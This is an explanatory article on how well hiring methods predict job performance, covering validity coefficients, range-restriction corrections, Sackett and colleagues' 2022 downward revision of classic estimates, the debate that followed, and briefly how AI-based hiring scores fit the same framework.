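# How well AI hiring scores predict job performance, compared with interviews, ability tests and other classic selection methods

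## What does it mean for a hiring method to be valid?

Personnel selection is how an employer chooses among job applicants. Psychologists have studied it since the first decade of the twentieth century, mostly by asking how well information available before hiring, such as a test result or an impression from an interview, predicts job performance. Employers now also buy scores from software that rates recorded interviews, ranks résumés or weights test answers by a rule fitted to data. The sellers of these scores claim, as test publishers always have, that people who score high will tend to perform better, and researchers can check both claims with the same statistic.

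### Predictors, criteria and the correlation between them

In hiring research, a predictor is any score that helps an employer choose among applicants. The criterion is the outcome researchers check it against, most often a supervisor's rating of job performance and sometimes a production or sales record. The validity coefficient is the correlation between the two, a number from -1 to 1. At 0 the predictor is no better than choosing at random, and at 1 it predicts the criterion perfectly. Validity is a matter of degree, and it depends on the criterion as well as the predictor. The same test might predict results in a training course well but job performance a year later only weakly.

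An invented example shows how the number is calculated. A firm gives five people a test, and a year later their supervisor rates each of them from 1 to 5. The average test score is 60 and the average rating is 3.

| Person | Test score | Distance from average | Rating | Distance from average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | -20 | 2 | -1 | 20 |
| Ben | 50 | -10 | 4 | +1 | -10 |
| Carla | 60 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
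| Dev | 70 | +10 | 1 | -2 | -20 |
| Ella | 80 | +20 | 5 | +2 | 40 |

Ana and Ella are on the same side of the average both times, so their products are positive. Ben and Dev switch sides, so their products are negative. The products add up to 30. The correlation is that sum divided by the largest sum that scores with this much spread could produce. The squared distances from the average add up to 1,000 for the test and 10 for the ratings, so the largest possible sum is the square root of 1,000 × 10, or 100. The correlation is therefore 30/100, or .30. This is an observed validity, meaning a correlation with no statistical correction. Dev had the second-best test score but was the weakest worker of the five, and misses like that are common at .30.

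Five people are too few to establish anything, and real studies have been small as well. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarized 85 years of research in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* and put the usual number of employees per study at 40 to 70. With 50 people, a method whose true validity is .30 will often show a correlation anywhere from about zero to .5 by luck. Chance accounts for much of the disagreement between studies of the same method. Psychologists found this in the late 1970s, when they began to pool the studies statistically, a technique called meta-analysis. For decades before that, they had taken the disagreement as proof that a test worked in one workplace and failed in the next. The figures people quote for a method, such as ".42 for structured interviews", are nearly always averages from meta-analyses.

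### What a coefficient is worth

The step from a correlation to a better workforce rests on a short argument that Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, set out for the US Army. Express every score in standard deviations from the applicants' average, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If performance rises in a straight line with the predictor, the best guess at one person's performance is the validity times that person's predictor score. Any single guess may be badly wrong. Across a group of people the errors average out, which leaves:

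mean performance of the people hired = validity × their mean standardised predictor score

If an employer hires the top-scoring 10% of applicants and scores follow a bell curve, the people hired score on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. At a validity of .42, the average for structured interviews, they will perform on average 0.74 standard deviations better than a random draw from the same applicants, which puts the typical hire at about the 77th percentile. The gain is 0.54 at .31, the average for cognitive ability tests, and 0.42 at .24, the average for measures of vocational interests. These average validities come from *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

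Few employers can be that choosy. Schmidt and Hunter wrote that most hire between 30% and 70% of applicants, and the gain shrinks quickly as the share rises:

| Share of applicants hired | Mean predictor score of those hired | Gain at .42 | Gain at .31 | Gain at .24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

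An employer who hires the top half of applicants using a method with a validity of .42 gets a smaller gain in average job performance than one who hires the top tenth using a method with a validity of .24. An employer who must hire every applicant gains nothing from any selection method.

Schmidt and Hunter converted the gain to dollars by multiplying it by the standard deviation of performance in dollars, which they set at no less than 40% of salary. For a $40,000 job, that is $16,000 a year. Hiring the top tenth at a validity of .42 would then bring in about $11,800 more output per hire per year than hiring at random, and at .31 about $8,700. Hardly any employers hire at random, so the relevant figure is usually the difference between the old method and the new one, here about $3,100. The choice of method also matters more in jobs where output varies more between workers. Schmidt and Hunter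 reported that one standard deviation of output is 19% of the average worker's output in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32% in skilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional ones.

An employer's gain from using a hiring method is proportional to the method's validity coefficient, not to its square. Brogden showed that, when the relation between predictor and criterion is a straight line and the two sets of scores have the same shape of distribution, the validity equals the share of the possible gain that the employer captures. A predictor with a validity of .30 then delivers 30% of the improvement that perfect prediction would give. People new to these coefficients often square them, which gives the share of the variance in performance that the predictor accounts for. At .30 that share is 9%, which sounds close to useless, and for forecasting one person's performance the predictor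 nearly is. The typical error of the forecast shrinks by only about 5%, and of two applicants chosen at random, the one with the higher score turns out to be the better worker about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Brogden's definition also works on raw data. In his table, 51 people have an average criterion score of 4.00. The 12 with the highest predictor scores averaged 4.91 on the criterion, while the 12 with the highest criterion scores averaged 6.02. Selecting by the predictor therefore gained 0.91 of a possible 2.02 points, or 45%. According to *Developing Your Assessment Strategy*, the US Office of Personnel Management's guidance for federal agencies, useful assessments have validities of .20 to .60.

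A hiring method's validity varies around its average. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, suggested reading the figure for structured interviews as ".42, plus or minus .24", because they estimated that the middle 80% of validities run from .18 to .66. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in interview quality, such as whether a firm trains its interviewers or takes shortcuts, and some may come from differences in how studies measured performance. A cautious employer might prefer a method with a lower average but less risk of a very low validity. Scored biographical questionnaires average .38, a little below structured interviews, but the low end of their range is .26.

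### The classic methods

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks applicants different questions and gives each an overall rating based on general impressions. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions, usually drawn from an analysis of the job, and the interviewer scores the answers against a set scale. A cognitive ability test measures reasoning, memory, and verbal and mathematical skill. It is cheap, and an employer can give it to anyone.

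A work sample test makes the applicant do part of the job. Schmidt and Hunter's example is repairing a set of defective electric motors. A job knowledge test measures what the applicant knows about the work, such as a machinist's knowledge of metal-cutting tools. Both suit only people who have already learned the trade. Biographical data tests, or biodata, contain questions about past behaviour. One sample question in OPM's *Biographical Data (Biodata) Tests* is "How many books have you read in the last 6 months?" A single answer predicts little, and the forecast comes from the pattern across items, often 10 to 30 of them. Other widely used methods include personality and integrity questionnaires; situational judgement tests, where applicants say what a person would or should do in a described situation; and assessment centres, where applicants go through a series of simulated tasks.

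Sackett and colleagues sort these methods with an old distinction between samples and signs. A work sample, or an interview question about a time when the applicant handled a particular problem, samples behaviour like that on the job. An ability or personality test provides a sign by measuring a general trait that ought to matter for the job. Samples tend to have higher validities, but they take longer to build and many work only for experienced applicants.

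### Learned predictors

A learned predictor is a score whose rule comes from machine learning or a language model rather than from a person. In an automated video interview, the applicant records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Software transcribes the speech, sometimes adds features of the voice or face, and feeds the result to a model, which developers have typically trained to reproduce human interviewers' ratings. Sackett and colleagues point to research on such scoring as a way to bring interviews to high-volume hiring, where structured interviews by people are hard to run. Résumé models use the text of an application, or facts drawn from it, to estimate an outcome recorded for earlier applicants, such as whether the firm invited them to interview.

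A language-model rater is a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, that rates an answer or résumé using a scoring guide. The employer may never have trained it on the company's own data. Other models learn how best to combine scores or individual answers from ordinary tests, so only the weighting is new.

Classic and learned predictors overlap. Empirically keyed biodata, a classic method, scores each answer by how well it predicted performance in an earlier group of workers, which is a simple way of fitting a rule to data. The profession and regulators also still use the existing idea of validity for the newer tools. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the field's professional body, sets out how to check a selection method in its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). SIOP's statement on artificial intelligence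 (2024) applies those principles to every selection procedure, including those built on machine learning.

### Who takes the test, and when

In a predictive study, researchers score applicants before the firm hires anyone and later measure the performance of those hired, which is the situation the employer cares about. This takes a long time, and nobody can rate the work of the applicants the firm rejected. In a concurrent study, researchers avoid the wait by testing current employees and comparing their scores with their performance.

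The employees in a concurrent study already have jobs, so they have less reason than applicants to try hard or to fake. They have also passed some earlier selection and stayed. Both designs therefore usually have a narrower spread of scores than a full applicant pool would, which lowers the correlation. This effect is called range restriction, and disagreement over how much to correct for it in each design led to the 2022 revision of the classic estimates. Sackett and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses are concurrent, as are 53 of the 54 work-sample studies.

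The US Employment Service ran over 700 studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery. Most tested people already in the job. The rest had an unusually clean design. Sackett and colleagues report that applicants took the test at Employment Service offices and the hiring employer never saw the scores. Low scorers therefore got jobs too, and the data included their later ratings.

### Why a fitted model needs new people

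When the hiring method is a trained model, the choice of whom to test matters for another reason. The model will predict performance better for the employees it was trained on than for anyone else, because it fits their quirks along with patterns that hold in general.

The effect can be large. Suppose a firm has performance ratings for 100 employees and 20 random facts about each one, such as the digits of a lottery ticket. An ordinary regression can still combine these facts into a score that correlates about .45 with those employees' ratings, which is higher than the average validity of a structured interview. Among the next 100 employees, the same score will have zero correlation with performance, apart from chance variation. With 99 such facts, the score would fit the first group's ratings perfectly.

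The remedy is to set aside a test group before fitting the model and compute the validity only on that group. When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. They split the sample into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, score the tenth, and repeat until everyone has a score from a model fitted without their rating. The test group becomes part of the fitting if a developer tries fifty versions of a model, or fifty wordings of the instructions to a language model, and reports whichever did best on that group.

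The same reasoning applies to the employer's gain from selection, which *Prediction in Future Samples Studied in Terms of the Gain from Selection* (Gross, 2025) defines as the average performance of people chosen from a future sample with an equation fitted on an earlier one. The paper works out how this gain depends on the size of the earlier sample and the number of predictors. Classic methods can also depend on the sample used to build them. OPM warns that biodata tests need large samples to build and validate the scoring, and may need more later to check that the items still work for new applicants. An ability test with a fixed answer key has much less of this problem because the key was not fitted to performance ratings.

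### Error in the criterion

So far the supervisor's rating has served as the measure of performance, but a second supervisor would often rate the same employee differently. The correlation between two supervisors' ratings is called interrater reliability, and researchers mostly use .52 or .60 for ratings of job performance. Noise in the ratings lowers every validity coefficient, even for a predictor that predicts the work itself very well.

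The standard correction is to divide the observed validity by the square root of the interrater reliability. If each rating is true performance plus a random error unique to that supervisor, and a single supervisor's rating correlates .775 with true performance, then two supervisors' ratings correlate .775 × .775, or .60, with each other. That .60 is the interrater reliability, and its square root is .775. The predictor's correlation with the rating is likewise its correlation with true performance times .775, so dividing by .775 recovers the correlation with true performance. In the older Employment Service studies, the average observed validity of the ability test was .25, which becomes .32 when divided by the square root of .60.

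This is one of the steps toward operational validity, the estimated validity among all applicants if the criterion were measured without error. The gain formula above should use operational validity. Researchers don't correct for measurement error in the predictor, because the employer will have to hire on the imperfect scores.

Correcting for a reliability of .60 raises every coefficient by 29%, and correcting for .52 raises it by 39%, so two methods with identical results can appear to differ only because their meta-analysts assumed different reliabilities. For that reason, Sackett and colleagues used .60 for any method whose studies did not supply their own figure. They later made an exception for assessment centres, which firms use mainly to choose managers, because newer work had put the reliability of ratings of managers' performance at .46. Using that figure raised the estimate for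 assessment centres from .29 to .33, although the underlying correlations had not changed.

Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon objected to this correction in 2000. Two supervisors may disagree because they see different parts of a person's work, in which case their disagreement is partly information rather than error, and the correction pushes the validity estimate too high. Sackett and colleagues call this a minority position and say the field is close to a consensus in favor of the correction. The formula also assumes that supervisors' errors are independent. If both supervisors happen to like the same employee, their shared liking raises the interrater reliability and is counted as performance, and the correction does not remove it.

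## Why were the estimates for classic methods cut in 2022?

For more than twenty years, the standard reference on hiring methods was Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, which put the operational validity of cognitive ability tests at .51. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues lowered that estimate to .31 and reduced most of the other well-known figures. Some of the changes came from newer data, but the main reason was that researchers had long adjusted validity coefficients upward for range restriction, and Sackett and colleagues concluded that these adjustments were usually far too large.

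### How a narrower group lowers a correlation

The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* illustrates range restriction with two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Among 668 people who took both, the scores correlate .66. Among only those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the correlation is .43. It is lower because this group has no low scorers, and the contrast between low and high scorers produced much of the original correlation.

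An employer has performance ratings only for the people it hired, so researchers have to estimate the correlation between scores and performance among all applicants. They use the U ratio, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired.

The correction rests on a short piece of algebra. Measure the predictor and the criterion in standard deviations of the people hired. Within that group, the best straight-line forecast of performance has a slope of r, the observed correlation, and the variance of the errors around the line is 1 − r². Now assume that the same line and the same scatter would also hold for the rejected applicants. Among all applicants the predictor has a standard deviation of U, so the predictable part of performance has a standard deviation of rU and a variance of r²U². Adding the error variance gives a total of 1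 + r²(U² − 1). The correlation among applicants is the standard deviation of the predictable part divided by that of the whole:

r_c = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection* gives the same formula, usually called Thorndike's Case 2, in a slightly different form. In the admissions example, U is 1.95 and the formula raises the correlation from .43 to .68, close to the true .66. The correction can be inaccurate when the relation between the scores is curved or when the scatter is wider at one end than the other.

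In the older studies of the US Employment Service's ability test, correcting for unreliable ratings raised the average validity from .25 to .323. This correction comes before the one for range restriction because researchers estimate the reliability of ratings from employees, who are already a restricted group. With a U ratio of 1.5, the top of the range restriction formula is .323 × 1.5, or .484, and the bottom is the square root of 1 + .104 × 1.25, or 1.063. Dividing the two gives a validity of .46.

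The estimate depends heavily on the value of U:

| Assumed U ratio | Estimated validity among applicants |
|---|---|
| 1.00 (no restriction) | .32 |
| 1.06 | .34 |
| 1.16 | .37 |
| 1.50 | .46 |
| 2.00 | .56 |

Every row uses the same test, workers and ratings. Raising the U ratio from 1 to 1.5 adds .13 to the estimate, nearly twice what the correction for unreliable ratings added.

### Direct and indirect restriction

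The formula applies to direct restriction, in which the employer hires on the predictor alone, from the top score down. Hardly any employer does this. Firms normally hire on something else, or on a mixture of scores and impressions. This is called indirect restriction, and it narrows the spread of a predictor's scores only to the extent that the predictor is correlated with whatever the firm did use.

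*A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) compared hiring on the predictor itself with hiring on a third score. Suppose the predictor, the criterion and the third score all correlate .50 with one another, and a firm hires the top half of its applicants. If it hires on the predictor, the predictor's correlation with the criterion falls to .33 among those hired, and its standard deviation falls to 60% of its original size. If it hires on the third score, the correlation falls only to .41 and the predictor's standard deviation to about 90%.

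The same arithmetic works for other cases. If scores follow a bell curve, the U ratio depends on how strongly the predictor correlates with the real basis for hiring and on how choosy the firm was:

| Correlation of predictor with basis for hiring | U if the firm hired the top 50% | Top 30% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| .50 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| .70 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
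| .90 | 1.44 | 1.57 | 1.75 |
| 1.00 (direct restriction) | 1.66 | 1.94 | 2.43 |

The U ratio barely changes until the correlation between the new predictor and the firm's old way of hiring reaches about .70, the threshold Sackett and colleagues give for a sizeable effect. Different kinds of predictor, such as an interview and a reasoning test, almost always correlate less than .50 with each other. Even a firm that hired only the top tenth of applicants would need a correlation of about .82 to get a U ratio of 1.5.

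Range restriction can be substantial even when nobody was hired on the new test, if the old and new predictors measure the same thing. For example, a company might replace one vendor's reasoning test with another's and check the new test on employees it chose with the old one.

Restriction is also large when the firm used the predictor as one part of its hiring score, because a part correlates strongly with the whole. If the scores correlate .25 with one another on average, each correlates .79 with the total when there are two scores, .71 when there are three and .66 when there are four. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school that added an entrance test to school grades and admitted the fifth with the highest combined scores. The test correlated .57 with later success among all the applicants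 and .37 among those admitted.

Indirect restriction lowers a correlation more than the narrowing of the predictor suggests, so the formula for direct restriction corrects it too little. Other formulas handle this case, but one needs the correlation between the predictor and the actual hiring score, another needs the applicants' standard deviation, and researchers often have neither.

Ignoring indirect range restriction still underestimates validity when the restriction is weak. If all three correlations in the 2007 example were .30 instead of .50, hiring the top half of applicants on the third score would lower the observed validity from .30 to about .26.

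### Why one correction for every study overshoots

A meta-analysis of a hiring method may cover hundreds of studies, few of which report everything needed to correct them individually. Researchers usually averaged the U ratios from the studies that reported one and used that average to correct the whole set. This works if the reporting studies are typical of the rest, but Sackett and colleagues showed that they usually aren't.

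A researcher needs the spread of scores among applicants to calculate a U ratio, which measures how much hiring narrowed that spread. Concurrent studies test only current employees, so the ratios generally come from predictive studies. In many of those, the firm used the test to decide whom to hire, which can narrow the spread a lot. Employees in concurrent studies were hired some other way and took the test afterwards, so the narrowing is usually small. Since about 80% of the pooled studies are concurrent, researchers were applying a large correction from predictive studies to a majority of studies that did not need one so large.

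In a hypothetical example, ten studies examine a test whose validity is .35 in every applicant pool, after correcting for noise in the ratings. In eight concurrent studies, the U ratio is 1.05 and the test correlates .34 with performance. In two predictive studies, the U ratio is 1.5 and the correlation is .24. The average correlation is .32, and correcting it with a U ratio of 1.5 gives .45, well above the true value. Correcting only the two predictive studies before averaging gives .34, slightly below the true value.

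A 1984 meta-analysis by Neal Schmitt and three co-authors found the same pattern in real data. Sackett, Berry and colleagues point out in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023) that the observed validities for ability tests in that analysis averaged .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the firm ignored the scores, and .26 in predictive studies where it hired on them. Critics of the revision cite other reviews in which concurrent and predictive studies give similar results, though at least one of those reviews did not separate firms that used the test from firms that didn't.

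Sackett and colleagues accept the correction formulas but object to using them with a U ratio from the wrong kind of study. Under what they call the principle of conservative estimation, they make no correction when they lack a sound basis for estimating range restriction, and accept that the figure is probably a little low. They therefore made no range restriction correction for the many published meta-analyses that don't separate predictive from concurrent studies.

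The flaw was simple enough that a reviewer for the *Journal of Applied Psychology* asked why the paper hadn't appeared 40 years earlier. Some practitioners said they were relieved, because they had never been able to reproduce the high published figures in their own companies.

### Where the .51 for ability tests came from

The old figure for ability tests, Schmidt and Hunter's .51, comes from John Hunter's 1983 analysis of the Employment Service studies for the US Department of Labor. It is the value for jobs of medium complexity, where the tests predicted performance somewhat better than they did across all jobs.

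Hunter did not have the applicants' standard deviation for each job, so he used the standard deviation of test scores pooled across workers in all the jobs. It was about 50% larger than the average standard deviation within a single job, which gave the U ratio of 1.5. In effect, he estimated how well the test would work if the entire workforce applied for every job.

Applicants for a particular job are more alike than the workforce as a whole. In 1994 Sackett and Daniel Ostgaard compared the two for many jobs and found that the standard deviation within an applicant pool was about 10% smaller on average. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, also identify using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools as a source of overcorrection.

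In their 2023 reply, Sackett and colleagues repeated Hunter's procedure on a newer set of Employment Service studies, which covers about 38,000 people, as many as the older set. After the 10% reduction, the estimated spread among applicants was only 6% wider than the spread among employees, a U ratio of 1.06. Without the reduction it would have been about 18% wider, still far below Hunter's 50%. In 2019, other researchers reexamined hundreds of the original technical reports and found a U ratio of about 1.3, which the same reduction lowers to 1.16. With the observed validity of .25, the ratios of 1.06 and 1.16 give the .34 and .37 in the first table above.

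A small U ratio also fits the design of these studies, since the employers hired without seeing the scores.

A committee of the US National Research Council had reached a similar result decades earlier. Its average estimate for the same test battery was .30, and about 90% of the jobs fell between .20 and .40 (National Academies, *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, 1989). Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, note that the committee had already raised the problem with the workforce standard deviation. They defend Hunter's choice, arguing that the Employment Service was advising people from across the workforce.

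### The revised estimates

The table shows the 1998 estimates beside the revised ones. The last column gives the range that holds the middle 80% of validities across settings (the average plus or minus 1.28 standard deviations).

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 |
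| Empirically keyed biodata | .35 | .38 | .26 to .50 |
| Work sample tests | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 | .05 to .57 |
| Assessment centres | .37 | .29 (later .33) | .17 to .41 |
| Vocational interests | .10 | .24 | −.08 to .56 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaires | .31 | .21 | .02 to .40 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 |
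| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 to .21 |

The estimate for work samples fell the most, by .21, followed by ability tests at .20 and unstructured interviews at .19. Two estimates rose, biodata slightly and vocational interests from .10 to .24. According to SIOP's summary of the work, the estimate for interests rose because the newer one measures how well a person's interests fit the particular job. The older one measured whether people with, say, artistic interests are better workers in general.

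The cut lowers the expected gain in performance from about 0.9 standard deviations to 0.54 for an employer who hires the top tenth of applicants on an ability test.

The ranking of methods also changed. Schmidt and Hunter treated ability tests as the starting point of any hiring system and judged other methods by what they added to those tests. In the revised list, ability tests rank fifth, behind four methods that firms build around a specific job. When the estimate for assessment centres rose to .33, ability tests fell behind them too.

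The list contains no machine-learned predictors. Sackett and colleagues only reworked existing meta-analyses, and in 2023 they were still waiting for enough validity studies to compare automated video interviews and similar tools with the older methods.

### How much validity varies between settings

The ranges in the table are wide, so an employer's result may be far from the average. Schmidt and Hunter published only averages, which don't show this variation. Unstructured interviews and interest measures have essentially no validity, or a negative one, in about a tenth of settings. Integrity tests and ability tests have the same average validity, .31, but the bottom of the range is .05 for integrity tests and .13 for ability tests.

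The estimates vary partly because a single label can cover quite different tools, and separating those tools has often made the estimates more consistent. Biodata questionnaires average .38 when scored with empirical keys and .22 when scored by a rule that experts reasoned out in advance. General conscientiousness questionnaires average .21, with a standard deviation of .15. Those that ask how people behave at work average .25, with an estimated standard deviation of zero.

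How well a method is carried out matters too. A 1987 meta-analysis found that assessment centres predicted better when psychologists and managers rated the applicants together than when either group rated them alone. The type of job probably matters for some predictors. Agreeableness, for example, may be more useful in a team than in solitary work.

Sackett and colleagues therefore advise employers to look in the original meta-analyses for results on similar jobs, and to search for individual studies in similar settings. They also see value in employers studying their own workforce. In their reply to commentators, they describe the pooled averages as a road map to methods likely to be useful, and warn against expecting the average validity in a given firm.

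### Ability tests in this century

The .51 estimate for ability tests is based on data more than 50 years old. Soon after the revision, a team that included Sackett pooled 113 studies of ability tests and job performance from the 21st century. The average observed validity was .16, and corrections for unreliable ratings and range restriction raised it to .23. An estimate of .23 would move ability tests from fifth to twelfth place in the ranking.

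The team had presented those results only at a conference. The published version, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), covers 153 samples and 40,740 people. The observed validity is again .16. The corrected validity is .22 with a standard deviation of .11, so it ranges from about .08 to .36 across the middle 80% of settings. The researchers corrected only the predictive studies for range restriction.

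The earlier drop, from .51 to .31, came mostly from changing the correction, but the drop from .31 to .22 shows up in the raw correlations, which averaged .25 in the old Employment Service studies and .16 in the new ones. Even using Hunter's U ratio of 1.5 would raise the new figure only to about .30.

The researchers suspect that jobs have changed. The old data came mostly from manufacturing, where performance meant the quantity and quality of a person's output. Work now depends more on teams, and supervisors may also be rating cooperation and helpfulness, which ability tests predict less well. The pooled correlations alone cannot confirm this hypothesis.

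A ranking by average validity leaves out some advantages of ability tests. They are cheap, suit any applicant and predict how well people learn. Sackett and colleagues still call them the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training, though as of 2023 nobody had rechecked whether the training estimates had been overcorrected in the same way.

### Combining methods

Most employers use more than one method, and the revision lowered the estimates for combinations less than those for single methods. Sackett and colleagues took five common predictors (ability tests, conscientiousness questionnaires, biodata, structured interviews and integrity tests) and calculated the validity of every combination of one to five of them. The average validity was .51 with the older estimates and .47 with the revised ones.

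The role of ability tests changed much more. The researchers added situational judgement tests as a sixth predictor and calculated the weights that best predicted performance. Each weight is the number of standard deviations by which predicted performance rises when that score rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Predictor | Weight with older estimates | Weight with revised estimates |
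|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | .40 | .23 |
| Structured interview | .38 | .39 |
| Integrity | .16 | .28 |
| Biodata | .06 | .26 |
| Conscientiousness | .09 | −.04 |
| Situational judgement | −.09 | −.13 |

The conscientiousness questionnaire overlaps with the other predictors and adds little once they are in the equation, so its negative weight here does not mean that conscientious people perform worse.

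Dropping the ability test from the combination of six methods lowers its validity from .66 to .46 with the older estimates, but only from .61 to .56 with the revised ones. Among smaller combinations of equal size, those with and without an ability test had almost identical average validities. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024), a later and fuller analysis of the same six methods, also found that excluding ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity.

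This matters to employers because ability tests have the largest average score gap between Black and White test takers of any method in the revision, 0.79 standard deviations. Under the old estimates, giving the test less weight to hire a more diverse group made predictions much worse. The 2024 analysis found that excluding the test substantially reduces the gap in hiring rates. Bringing the lower group's hiring rate up to 80% of the higher group's still requires some loss of validity, but less than researchers used to think.

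### Correcting a single new study

Like the meta-analysts, an employer or test vendor that runs its own study needs a credible standard deviation for applicants' scores to make the correction. Sackett and colleagues say a firm that tests its current employees can get one by giving the same test to new applicants at the same time and not using their scores to hire. A publisher's norms may do if they come from people in the same occupation, but the researchers are very sceptical of norms for the general population.

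They also warn against calculating the U ratio from the share of applicants a firm hires. A firm that takes half its applicants may not have taken the top half on the test. If it had, the U ratio would be 1.66, and the .32 from the Employment Service example would become .49. But if the firm never looked at the test scores, most of that increase would be fictitious.

Applying the average U ratio from a meta-analysis to a new concurrent study repeats the mistake that inflated the older estimates. Using it for a predictive study also calls for great caution. If no trustworthy ratio is available, the advice is to leave out the range restriction correction and tell the client that the validity is probably an underestimate.

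## Do the lower estimates hold up?

In 2023 several specialists in range restriction published objections to the revision, mostly to its new figure for ability tests. Both sides accept the correction formulas but disagree about how much hiring had narrowed the spread of scores in concurrent studies, which test people already in the job, and about what to do when nobody recorded that spread.

### How much restriction do concurrent studies have?

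Sackett and colleagues left most concurrent studies uncorrected because they expect the U ratio there to be below 1.1. The ratio can be much larger only if the predictor correlates very strongly with whatever the firm hired on and the firm rejected most applicants. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that neither condition is far-fetched. They reanalysed the revision's figures and concluded that a correlation of .90 is plausible. They also cite several studies in which hiring 30% of applicants or fewer was not extreme.

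A correlation that high sounds more plausible if the old basis for hiring was a manager's whole judgement of a candidate rather than a single interview. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, makes this case for ability tests. Firms that have never used a reasoning test still look for people who reason well and learn fast, using schooling and interviews. People also tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. Kulikowski quotes a 2010 article co-written by Sackett, which called cognitive ability "the workhorse of employee selection", and asks why the workers in these studies would have been an exception.

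Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, add that employers regularly recheck tests they already use, so some concurrent studies cover people who were hired using the test being studied. Firms also dismiss weak workers during probation, promote strong ones out of the job, and lose top candidates to other offers. Each of these makes the group being studied a little less varied.

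Sackett and colleagues agree that heavy range restriction can occur in a concurrent study. They say this requires a correlation above .70 between the method used to hire and the one being studied, in a firm that hired 10% of applicants or fewer, and they find it implausible that the average study in these meta-analyses met both conditions. Ability tests correlate about .50 with biodata, .38 with unstructured interviews and .30 with structured ones, all below .70. *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023), their formal reply to Oh and colleagues, makes the same argument and supports correcting any concurrent study for which the necessary data exist.

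College admissions offer a useful check because colleges openly use test scores to select students. Sackett and colleagues cite data from 174 American colleges, where the average U ratio for SAT scores was 1.2. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, and the ratio would have been 1.54 if they had selected on the SAT alone. Colleges are not employers, but a test that a firm never used should show less range restriction than one it did use. For an unused test to reach a ratio of 1.2 at a firm that hired the top 30% of its applicants, the test would have to correlate about .65 with whatever the firm used to choose them.

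Ones and Viswesvaran also object that reviews, including the National Research Council's review of the Employment Service studies, found similar validities for ability tests in concurrent and predictive studies. If range restriction were much heavier in predictive studies, their observed validities should be lower. Sackett and colleagues reply that employers in the Employment Service programme never saw the scores under either design, so the similarity is not evidence of what happens when a firm hires on the test. This reply answers the objection for the Employment Service data, which are also the largest set.

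Oh and colleagues have a stronger objection to how Sackett and colleagues estimated the validity lost in uncorrected studies. Sackett's group used a formula called Case IV, which estimates the loss from how much hiring narrowed the spread of scores on the predictor. Suppose a firm hired people on the basis of interviews that predict performance. Applicants with low test scores were hired only if they interviewed well, so they are better workers on average than low scorers in general. This weakens the relation between test scores and performance among employees. Because the spread of test scores has barely changed, Case IV corrects for little of that loss.

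The size of this effect follows from the standard algebra for hiring on a third score. Take a concurrent study in which an ability test has a validity of .31 after correction for noise in the ratings, at a firm that hired its top 30% by its old method. The validity among all applicants would be:

| Correlation of the test with the old method | Old method's validity is .20 | Old method's validity is .40 |
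|---|---|---|
| .30 | .34 | .37 |
| .50 | .35 | .41 |

Correcting only for the narrower range of test scores would give .32 for the first row and .34 for the second. If firms had hired with an ordinary unstructured interview, with a validity of .19 and a correlation of .38 with ability, the estimate would be .34. So the uncorrected figure is probably a few hundredths too low, and it could be .10 too low if firms were already hiring well. Few firms hire strictly from the top down, so the real shortfall is smaller than the table implies.

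### Is leaving out the correction a safe default?

Leaving out the correction amounts to assuming a U ratio of exactly 1. Ones and Viswesvaran object in principle that "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates" and that research should aim for the most accurate figure. Sackett and colleagues accept that their figures may be low, but argue that correcting by too much would probably cause a larger error. If the true U ratio is 1.1, an uncorrected .31 should have been .34, so it is too low by .03. Correcting it with a ratio of 1.5 gives .44, which is too high by .10.

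Research on interviews shows how much a guess can change an estimate. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Allen Huffcutt and colleagues had no record of how the employees in the concurrent studies had been hired. They assumed that every firm had first kept the top half of applicants on an ability-based measure and then hired the best tenth of those it interviewed, or 5% of all applicants. This assumption raised their estimate of the validity of structured interviews from .48 to .70. Sackett and colleagues corrected only the predictive studies, used a higher reliability for the ratings, and got .45 from the same data.

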